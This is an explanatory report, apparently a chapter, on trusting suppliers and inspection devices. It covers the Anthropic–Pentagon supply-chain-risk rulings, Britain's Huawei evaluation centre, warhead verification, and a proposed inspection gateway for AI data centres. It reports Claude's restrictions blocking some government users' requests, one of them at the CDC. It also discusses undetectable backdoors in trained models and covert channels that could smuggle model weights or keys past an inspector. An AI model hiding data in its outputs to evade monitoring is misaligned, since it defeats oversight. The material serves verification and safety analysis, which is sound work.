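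Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon held that a contractor should have no veto over lawful military decisions. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in one of the two cases, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It said a company may refuse the military as a customer, but once it is embedded in military systems, officials answerable to the public must decide how to use those systems.

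Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

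### Can a supplier alter an installed model?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. If Anthropic could disable or change the model during an operation, Claude Gov would belong in the same row of the table as Ruter's bus.

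An Anthropic executive testified that the company's model has no link to Anthropic once installed. He said the installed model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. Nor can the company patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each replacement before anyone uses it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The executive had an interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon, which controls the systems and was well placed to contradict him, offered no evidence that he was wrong.

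The government then changed its argument. It told the California court that access to the installed model was not its "true concern", and that it feared a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned" before delivery.

On 27 August 2026 the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled against the government on most of the claims. She found that it had punished Anthropic for public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had not given the company a chance to respond before acting. She noted that the government had presented nothing to suggest that the Pentagon's tests would miss a planted flaw, and that it conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She wrote that many defence software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them in having argued in public. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

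On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, cited three facts in support of the exclusion. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

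The two courts were applying different definitions of a supply chain risk:

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last act on the list | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stays in force |

Future updates were enough because the majority read "manipulate" to cover any deliberate shaping of what a product does, including training a model, whatever the reason. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about access after installation. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send new versions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain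 Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also accepted Hegseth's choice to make a clean break rather than slowly review each system that used Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she read "manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The article adds that the ruling could apply to any developer able to send updates, and to any online service that can cut off a customer for not paying.

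The government's later argument is technically sound. A model's trainer can plant behaviour that tests do not find, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models no efficient test can find it. Judge Lin's conclusion about testing rested on the government's failure to present evidence, and the published research gives more reason to doubt it than the government did. But the argument applies to every AI supplier, so it cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded this one. A contract allowing all lawful uses would not remove the danger, since a dishonest supplier could sign it and still plant a backdoor.

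The refusals that the majority cited are a different problem because they are visible. A buyer can test for them before installing a model and keep the old version if the new one refuses a necessary task. Having a second supplier gives the buyer more protection. Judge Lin's order describes one refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve it. Law and policy determine whether a buyer must rely on such precautions or may drop a supplier whose restrictions it finds unacceptable. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, but they disagreed about the designation, which also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

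Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such requests are usually unlikely to succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most, given the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. The ban on Claude in Pentagon work remains in force in the meantime.

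### Restricting only suppliers that keep access

European companies have proposed a rule based on the access a supplier keeps after delivery. The European Commission's proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers of information technology. In a joint letter in late 2026, which the Greek trade outlet Infocom describes, industry associations objected that this gives the Commission too much freedom to impose bans. The signatories include Connect Europe and GSMA Europe for telecoms, ACEA for carmakers, CISPE for cloud companies and E.DSO for electricity distributors.

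The associations ask that restrictions based on a supplier's identity apply only to hardware or software that the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation. Regulators would first have to assess the risk with technical criteria, and could exclude a supplier only if milder measures were not enough. The associations also want fair compensation and realistic deadlines for replacing equipment. They warn that if the EU excluded openly released AI models by country of origin, Europe could end up dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU.

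The signatories have an obvious interest, since their members would have to replace the banned equipment, but their test is sensible. It would cover Ruter's Chinese bus and most hosted AI models but spare a sealed Chinese component that nobody can reach. It would also give manufacturers a reason to sell products that work without a permanent link.

Its weakness is that regulators can apply it only to access they know about. The developer of the drone's open-weight vision model has no connection to the drone, so the model would pass even if its weights contained a backdoor triggered by a painted mark. A regulator who examined one of Hezbollah's pagers would probably have noticed only that it could receive messages.

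## Huawei equipment in British and European telecoms networks

Britain made the longest public attempt by any country to use equipment from a supplier it did not trust. Huawei is a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of telecoms equipment. British officials have managed the risk of its products since about 2004. Telecoms equipment receives new software for as long as it is in use, so Britain inspected Huawei's products continually and limited where operators could install them.

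### The evaluation centre at Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned the laboratory that inspected its own products, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Several safeguards reduced it:

- Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.
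- The NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the staff examined.
- An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and the telecoms industry.
- The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered. For 2017 to 2020 they found only minor lapses, such as late deliveries of equipment.

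The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. They had access to Huawei's source code and tested its equipment in replicas of the operators' networks. The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Staff completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and 24 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of them out of the building.

When the staff found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. Huawei had to know about a flaw to fix it, but attackers could also use a list of unfixed flaws. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might not get the details until British networks had dealt with the danger, as happened in 2019.

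### Matching the source code to the installed software

The centre needed reproducible builds to confirm that the networks ran the code its staff had read. In 2011 it first tried to match the source code to the installed software, but failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it within a year.

Access to the full source code was not enough to verify Huawei's equipment. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, Huawei's own engineers examined four products and could not rebuild them consistently. After a lot of joint work, one broadband product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on software versions that their networks did not have.

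The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* traced the difficulty to the way Huawei compiled its software:

- The virtual machines that Huawei used for compiling still contained remnants of earlier builds.
- Some tools were long out of date, and some gave different results from the same source code.
- Components with the same version number had different contents.
- Teams within the company kept track of their code in different ways.

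A mismatch was not evidence of tampering, because this disorder alone would produce one, and it could also have hidden real tampering. The centre had already accepted a looser standard than an exact copy, which let the rebuilt software differ from Huawei's release if the differences were easy to explain.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, and Huawei also met the standard for eight builds in 2020. This was a small part of what Britain used, since the four mobile operators had five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software between them. The NCSC wanted Huawei's process to produce matching builds routinely, but in 2019 they were still a special project for Britain. Huawei promised to extend them to all official releases of its network products for Britain from December 2020.

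### "Limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported to the government's National Security Adviser each year. In its *2016 Annual Report* and its 2017 report, the Board concluded that the centre's work gave assurance that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its judgement changed in 2018. The table also covers its *Annual Report 2020* and *Annual Report 2021*.

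| Report | Year examined | Overall judgement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | Only limited assurance | Installed software could not be matched to source code; an important outside component would lose support while still in use |
| 2019 | 2018 | Limited assurance | No material progress; several hundred flaws and other problems reported to operators |
| 2020 | 2019 | Limited assurance | Limited progress; far more flaws than the year before, partly because the centre had become better at finding them |
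| 2021 | 2020 | No overall improvement in quality | Steady progress on particular faults, but new problems kept appearing |

Two examples from the 2019 report show how basic the problems were. One version of the software for 4G base stations contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, in four different versions. A later release cut this to six copies but still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The centre also examined software on a circuit board that faces the public network, and found that about 11% of the direct calls to memory-copying functions were to unsafe ones. Some code redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one, which would mislead anybody checking the source.

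Much of the equipment also used an old operating system in which all programs shared one area of memory. Without the isolation that a separation kernel provides, a flaw in any program could expose everything else on the same board. Engineers had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% to fix.

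These findings concerned poor engineering. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and the Oversight Board reported no planted backdoor. One could still have gone undetected, because the centre could verify only a few builds. Careless code also reduces the need to plant a backdoor, since an attacker may be able to exploit the existing flaws.

Britain had no equivalent centre for Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main European competitors. The reports are therefore good evidence that Huawei's software was bad but weak evidence of how much worse it was than the alternatives.

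### The rules of January 2020

A mobile network has an access part, mainly the base stations that exchange radio signals with phones, and a core, the computers that identify subscribers, set up connections and direct traffic. On 28 January 2020 the NCSC (2020) published advice on using equipment from "high risk vendors", of which Huawei was the main example. It expected attackers to succeed against some networks whatever the operators did, so the rules aim to limit the damage as well as the likelihood of an attack:

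1. **No high-risk supplier in the core.** The ban also covers security functions, systems for lawful interception, and the software that manages the network or runs its functions on shared servers. The NCSC judged that nobody could manage the risk there. A hostile core could affect every customer, while a hostile base station directly affects only those nearby.
2. **At most 35% of the rest.** In 5G, the cap applies separately to base station sites and to expected traffic, so a supplier cannot stay under it by having few sites in the busiest places. In fibre networks it applies to the number of premises. The NCSC chose the figure to balance the danger of the supplier against the danger of having too few suppliers.
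3. **Two suppliers in older access networks.** For 4G and older fixed networks, the NCSC kept its existing advice to split the equipment roughly equally between two makers.
4. **Never two high-risk suppliers in one network.** The NCSC believed that effective risk management would then be impossible. If two companies answered to the same government and each had 35%, that government could influence 70% of the network.
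5. **None near certain sensitive sites.** The NCSC called the risk there impossible to mitigate. It did not give details, but a base station can learn which phones are nearby and when they come and go.
6. **None in sensitive networks.** These include networks that the government runs on and safety systems in critical infrastructure, where a failure could cost lives.
7. **No use without a plan that the NCSC has designed and oversees.** Operators cannot judge or manage a national risk on their own. Only Huawei had such a plan, and the Banbury centre was its main component.

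Operators whose networks exceeded these limits had up to three years to comply.

Government departments could still send their traffic over public networks that contained Huawei equipment. According to the NCSC, government networks are secured independently and do not rely on the public networks for their security. As with any encrypted message on an untrusted network, this protects the content but does not guarantee delivery. A supplier that shut down its base stations would cut off officials along with everyone else in the area.

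The cap on Huawei equipment limits the damage from a shutdown, but not evenly across regions. It applies to each operator's network as a whole, so an operator could comply while using only Huawei base stations in one region. If two operators did this in the same region, a shutdown would disable both networks there, and customers of one could not switch to the other.

### The Australian objection

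Australia had reached the opposite conclusion. In August 2018 its government told operators that using suppliers likely to take orders from a foreign government could leave a 5G network without adequate protection. It had found no combination of technical controls that reduced the risk enough. In October, Mike Burgess, who then ran Australia's signals intelligence agency, argued that the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it.

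The argument is based on a real change in network design. Older cores run on specialised equipment in a few secure buildings. A 5G core is mostly software that can run on ordinary servers, and operators may move parts of it close to the base stations to reduce delays. A hostile base station would then be near core functions and might share a server with them.

The British rules partly address this by classifying equipment by function, not location. If an operator moves the function that forwards users' traffic from a central building to a mast, the ban on high-risk suppliers still applies to it. The ban also covers the software that lets several functions share a server. This approach works only if operators secure the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts at thousands of sites instead of a few, which is harder.

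A malicious base station would still be dangerous under the British rules. The encryption between a phone and the network ends at the base station, which could therefore read anything the phone's apps have not encrypted separately. It could also stop working on command. Both dangers already existed in 4G, so they are reasons to exclude Huawei from any base station and have little to do with the fading distinction between core and edge in 5G.

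Experience has not settled the dispute. Britain's first 5G networks still depended on 4G cores, so the change that worried Australia had hardly begun. The Oversight Board had acknowledged in 2018 that 5G and edge computing would force the NCSC to revisit its assessment. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Huawei's equipment to attack a British network, but an adversary might be saving such access for a crisis.

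A ban would also have affected the two countries differently. Britain's mobile operators had only three major suppliers of access equipment, Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, and Huawei's share was large. Banning it would have reduced the diversity of supply, which also protects a network. A country with less Huawei equipment to replace could more easily ban the company over a risk it could not measure.

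### Why Britain changed its mind

The January rules lasted less than six months. The United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019, but the company had stockpiled parts and replaced many American components with its own designs. The NCSC thought the Banbury centre could keep up with these changes. On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to chips that other companies made to Huawei's designs with American tools, anywhere in the world. Almost every advanced chip factory used such tools.

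In its analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC considered four things that could happen next:

- Huawei could break the sanctions. It said it would not, and the United States might have responded by stopping it from supporting equipment already in use.
- Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips. The NCSC doubted that it could do this securely, given its record, and the United States could easily block this route too.
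- Huawei or a partner could make chips without American technology. The NCSC said that such a task would normally take decades. The centre would then have to inspect unfamiliar design tools as well as the products.
- The United States could lift the sanctions, which seemed unlikely.

The sanctions also covered the Banbury centre, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei might have been unable to send the centre the designs and software it was supposed to inspect. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not under sanctions, but this did not make the new products easier to inspect.

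Even limited assurance had depended on years of experience with Huawei's existing products, whose defects the centre understood fairly well. New chips, tools and software would have made much of that knowledge useless. On 14 July 2020 the NCSC advised operators not to buy any 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the sanctions, and the government announced that operators would have to remove all Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

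The inspection method therefore failed because Britain could no longer count on a stable product to inspect. Australia's view of 5G played no part in the NCSC's reasoning, so the reversal did not confirm it. The NCSC may have been too pessimistic about Huawei's ability to find new chips. In 2023 the company sold a phone with an advanced processor from a Chinese factory, although that factory still relied on foreign machines. But even if Huawei had found replacement chips, the centre would have had to learn a new product from the beginning.

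The NCSC judged that rapidly replacing much of the national network would be more dangerous than keeping the old Huawei equipment for a while, partly because the work would distract operators from more common cyberattacks. It also hoped to keep approving Huawei's fibre equipment for a short time, because Nokia was the only other major supplier.

### Removal in 2026

The government made the advice legally binding in October 2022, directing 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, UK government, 2022). Donelan, the minister responsible, told Parliament that a few operators could not meet some of the earlier deadlines without risking network failures (*2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment*, Donelan, 2022). She moved the legal deadline for removing Huawei from the core from January to December 2023, and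 the deadline for meeting the 35% cap from July to October 2023.

*Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the removal of Huawei equipment was still under way in January 2026 and had taken longer than the industry expected. It cites a connectivity specialist who blames the work for London's slow 5G compared with other British cities. That is plausible, but large cities are also hard to cover for other reasons, and one specialist's comments cannot show how much of the gap is due to the removal.

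A Vodafone network executive said in Data Center Dynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan* that the company has to replace older Huawei equipment on a mast before it can add 5G there, and that both come out of the same limited budget. He said Vodafone was on track, but with a plan that the removal had slowed down.

### The EU's revised Cybersecurity Act

The European Union had left its members to decide how far to restrict Huawei. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would require operators to remove high-risk suppliers from telecoms networks. They would have three years to comply after the law took effect, according to Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026).

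In July seven operator groups published an estimate of the cost that was about three times the Commission's. They had commissioned it from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association. TelecomTV's *What's up with… High-risk vendors, Telus, Telefónica* lists Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone among the seven.

| Part of the network | GSMA Intelligence | European Commission |
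|---|---|---|
| Mobile | €16–22 billion | €10–13 billion |
| Transport links between sites | €9–12 billion | Not counted |
| Fixed broadband | €5 billion | Not counted |
| Total | €30–40 billion | €10–13 billion |

About two thirds of the gap comes from the parts the Commission left out. For mobile networks alone, the operators' figure is only about 1.6 times the Commission's. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank ECIPE, objected that the operators' estimate counts the whole cost of replacement and not just the additional cost. If equipment lasts nine years and its ages are evenly spread, a third of it would need replacing within three years anyway.

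GSMA Intelligence also predicted that losing the Chinese suppliers would raise the price of mobile equipment by 24%, or by 42% if the largest remaining supplier won all of their business. It estimated that higher prices across all types of network would cost €8.5 billion from 2027 to 2030.

The consultancy Strand Consult disputes all this, according to Telepolis' *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty*. It says that about 70 5G networks in the EU already use no high-risk supplier, and that Germany, Italy and Spain account for more than 55% of the remaining problem. It estimates that replacing Huawei in German base stations would cost about €2.5 billion. It also argues that Britain and Denmark replaced their equipment painlessly and for much less than operators had forecast. Vodafone's experience suggests that the replacement in Britain was not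 painless.

The two sides have produced very different estimates before. In 2019 the trade association estimated the cost for Europe at €55 billion, while Strand Consult estimated it at about $3.5 billion. This time the operators had better data, because their own records cover almost half of the EU's mobile connections, but they also had the most to gain from a high estimate.

Germany and Spain publicly opposed compulsory removal in late May 2026. Member governments have since loosened the proposed deadlines, and in late November negotiators dropped the plan to designate whole countries as a cybersecurity concern. Regulators would probably have to make a separate case against each supplier.

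In 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged whether a supplier was high-risk by its market share, past behaviour, engineering quality and ability to keep supplying its customers. It also considered how much influence the supplier's home government had over it, and whether that government could attack Britain's networks. The NCSC warned operators not to assume that every high-risk supplier was Chinese. But because several of the criteria depend on the home country, judging suppliers one at a time could still exclude many of the same companies as a ban by country.

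## Devices that rival states must both trust

Britain inspected Huawei's equipment only for its own assurance. In arms control, two rival states must trust the same measuring device, and each assumes that the other has tampered with it. Engineers have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads since the late 1980s. A treaty limiting AI would raise the same problem for data centres.

### What a warhead inspection has to show

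Past treaties between the United States and Russia mainly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. The latest, New START, expired in February 2026. If a future treaty required each side to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead. Otherwise the inspected country could dismantle fakes and keep the weapons. No state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*.

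The inspectors cannot open the container, but they can measure the radiation that comes out of it. A full measurement would reveal how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how its designers arranged the material. Those details could help another country build better weapons.

Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier is a closed device that processes the measurement and shows only a result, such as a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device releases nothing else, even when it fails. The inspector must be sure that the light depends on the object in the container and not on a hidden switch. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's authentication.

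Some devices test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Inspectors might pick that warhead at random from deployed missiles. Template matching takes minutes instead of hours, but the device must store the template, which is secret.

### Designing together and choosing at random

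Each side wants to be the last to handle the device, because whoever has it last could alter it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe this conflict in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* under the heading "Who gets it last?" After a measurement the device may also contain secret data, so the host will not let the inspector take it away to examine it.

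Joint design removes part of the problem, because both sides agree on every component and neither may add a sealed part of its own. Britain and Norway began developing a device this way in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the device can confirm in a laboratory whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. The team tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples containing hundreds of grams of plutonium. The team also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language that needs a compiler and once in assembly code, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. The two governments call the device a research tool and say that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

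An agreed design does not prove that the finished device matches it, nor does it cover the device's surroundings. In a 2010 exercise, the host told the inspectors so little about the building and the containers that they could not judge whether the host might fake the measurement.

Random selection addresses the match between device and design. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues set out the steps in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*:

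1. The host presents several copies of the device, which should be identical.
2. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement.
3. The inspector picks another at random and takes it home, where engineers can dismantle it completely.
4. If that copy is clean, the inspector has some evidence that the copy in use is clean too.

Suppose the host has secretly altered five of ten copies. It succeeds only if the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one, which happens with probability

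5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%.

The inspector takes home an altered copy half the time. That risk may deter a state that fears exposure, but a 28% chance of successful cheating is still large. The inspector can reduce it by taking home more copies.

Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies n copies and the host takes all but two apart. The two sides then use the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspector has altered two copies, the chance that exactly those two remain is

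2 ÷ [n(n − 1)].

This figure is right for a plan that needs both devices. But one altered device might be enough to leak a secret. If only one copy is altered, the chance that it is among the last two is 2/n, which falls much more slowly as n grows.

| Copies supplied | Chance that two altered copies both remain | Chance that one altered copy remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 20% |
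| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2% |

Random selection works only if the copies are identical at the start and nobody alters the chosen one afterwards, which is hard to ensure for a large instrument deep inside the host's country. The engineers who take a copy apart must also be able to recognise tampering, and they might miss a hardware trojan in a modern processor. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method is no panacea, because someone still has to check the equipment, though at a better time and place.

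### A processor older than the treaty

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) looked for a processor that neither side had a reason to tamper with. They found that nearly all earlier prototypes relied on fairly complex hardware or software, and that none had satisfied both host and inspector. Their device connects an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, to a standard radiation detector.

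Kütt and Glaser's inspection device uses the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s with 4,237 transistors, where a current processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so inspectors would know what a genuine one looks like. Kütt and Glaser think it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw that would defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed. The device's whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and the chip is so slow that hiding extra functions in the software would be very difficult.

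The device records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the count in each group, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² ÷ T.

Identical objects give a small χ² because they differ only by random variation. If every group differs from the template by 2%, χ² is about 0.02² × 262,144 ≈ 105, plus a little for random variation. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their demonstration and said that treaty partners would have to negotiate the limit used in practice.

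Researchers made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The two sets of results did not overlap. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes. However, they used weak laboratory sources and no plutonium or weapons-grade uranium.

The argument from age covers only parts that are actually old. Factories still make the 6502, so a state could swap in a new chip with an old label. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy and ways to confirm a chip's age. The prototype also needs two modern circuit cards, one with a ready-made power supply. Kütt and Glaser published the designs of both cards, but inspectors would have to examine the physical cards separately.

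### Counting neutrons without a computer

Kowitt and colleagues object that even a vintage computer has programmable logic and stored software, both of which somebody must authenticate. Their device has neither and consists of about 500 large, common components, such as resistors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or test one by one.

The device fires a pulse of neutrons at the object. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so the arrival time shows a neutron's energy. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that weapons use, absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, when uranium-235 has removed many of them, and again at 95 to 105 microseconds, when it has removed few. It discards everything else before anyone can record it. The full signal passes through only 15 components, so the host can concentrate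 on those.

The inspector sees only the two counts. Even these could reveal something about the warhead, so the host places a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam and leaves it there for both the genuine warhead and the object under test. The counts should match if the objects match, but the inspector cannot separate the foil's effect from the warhead's.

In a trial with thin metal plates, the ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference is about six times the measurement error. Those figures come from the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily. On an unstable day, its output varied by more than 15% between identical runs. The team has not yet tested plutonium, realistic shapes or fakes with a different geometry. It also has not worked out how to authenticate the detector,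 cables and generator, and somebody could still swap a component during manufacture or shipping.

### One packet through an AI data centre

An AI treaty might forbid certain kinds of training or research. The inspector would want to know that a data centre does only the work its operator declares, while the host would want to protect its model weights and its customers' messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an untested design for a gateway between a data centre's computers and the outside world that contains no processor both sides must trust.

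Suppose a server in the data centre sends part of an answer to a customer. The answer travels in a packet, which has a payload, here the text, and a header with the addresses and numbers that network equipment needs. The packet goes through the gateway as follows:

1. **Rewriting:** the sender can choose some header fields freely, so it could hide a message in them. The gateway replaces these fields with random values and sets any padding to zero. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right program.
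2. **Re-timing:** the gateway holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between packets carry no message.
3. **Hashing:** a processor that the inspector relies on calculates a hash of the payloads of a group of packets. The packets continue to the customer, and only the hash goes to the inspector, along a separate optical fibre.
4. **Re-timing the hash:** a device under the host's control releases the hashes on a fixed schedule. This stops the inspector's processor from passing on secrets through their timing.
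5. **Splitting the light:** a passive optical splitter sends part of the light in that fibre to the host. The splitter has no processor or software. The host therefore sees everything the inspector receives, and can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the fibre carries nothing else.

The rewriting is necessary because small choices can carry a lot of data. A customer who picks port 5000 or port 5001 for each request sends one bit per request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second.

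A hash that covers too few tokens can reveal them to the inspector. If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fast chip could guess sequences of up to about six tokens in a month, so they recommend grouping at least ten tokens or hashing many packets together.

### Random numbers that neither side can fix

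Whoever chose the random header values could use them to send messages. Fixed values would solve that problem but create another, because outsiders can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. The host and the inspector therefore make the values together with a coin-flip protocol:

1. **Commit:** each side picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it, mixed with extra random digits so that the other side cannot guess it.
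2. **Reveal:** once both hashes have arrived, each side discloses its number and the extra digits. Each checks them against the hash it received.
3. **Combine:** both sides compare the two numbers digit by digit in binary, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match.

If the host picked 1011 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side's digits are random, each digit of the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other side chose. As in Myst, the key-splitting device, committing first stops either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's.

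A side that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice. The two sides would also generate the values in bulk beforehand and use them in strict order, so neither could save a convenient one for a particular packet. Each side can use its own splitters to watch the rewritten packets and check that the gateway used the right values.

### Checking a sample

The hashes commit the host to a record of its traffic but do not show what the computers did. The inspector later picks some hashes, and the host must supply the matching data in a separate secure facility. The facility recomputes the AI's answers without showing them to the inspector. If it accounts for enough of the data centre's work, little computing time is left for anything undeclared.

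The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips from a shipment. If the host has misreported a share p of its records and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues say that if 0.1% of records are false, an inspector who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of finding a false one, since the chance that every check misses is 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.041. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, which makes the method practical for a huge data centre. But if 0.01% of records are false, 3,200 checks find one only about 27% of the time, and the inspector would need about 32,000 checks for a 96% chance.

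The formula assumes that the inspector chooses at random after the host has committed to its records, and that a check never passes a false record. The host must also keep everything the gateway hashed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's data for a data centre with 100,000 chips would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the centre's cost.

### What could still get out

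Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Speed may not be the main difficulty, because the parts exist and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record every trade. The team thinks a small group could build a demonstration in a few months, and wants security specialists to attack it.

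Hidden messages in ordinary text are the largest known gap. A dishonest host could use the tolerance for rounding differences that recomputation allows to hide about 0.1 bit in each token. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the host controls all the output of a fully busy data centre. Exact recomputation would close the gap, and it is already possible if the checker uses the same hardware and settings.

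The host can also pretend that a computer failed partway through an answer, and use the stopping point as a signal. At a normal failure rate, this covert channel carries only about 1,250 bits a day, far too few to send a model. But it could send the short answer to a secret calculation, or a 256-bit key in about five hours.

The gateway must be the only route by which data can leave the building. Radio signals, power lines and even heat can carry information, so inspectors would have to monitor the site physically. The inspector's processor would also stay on the host's premises, which again raises the question of who last had a chance to tamper with it. The design also does not restrict messages hidden in incoming data.

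### Trusted hardware inside the chips

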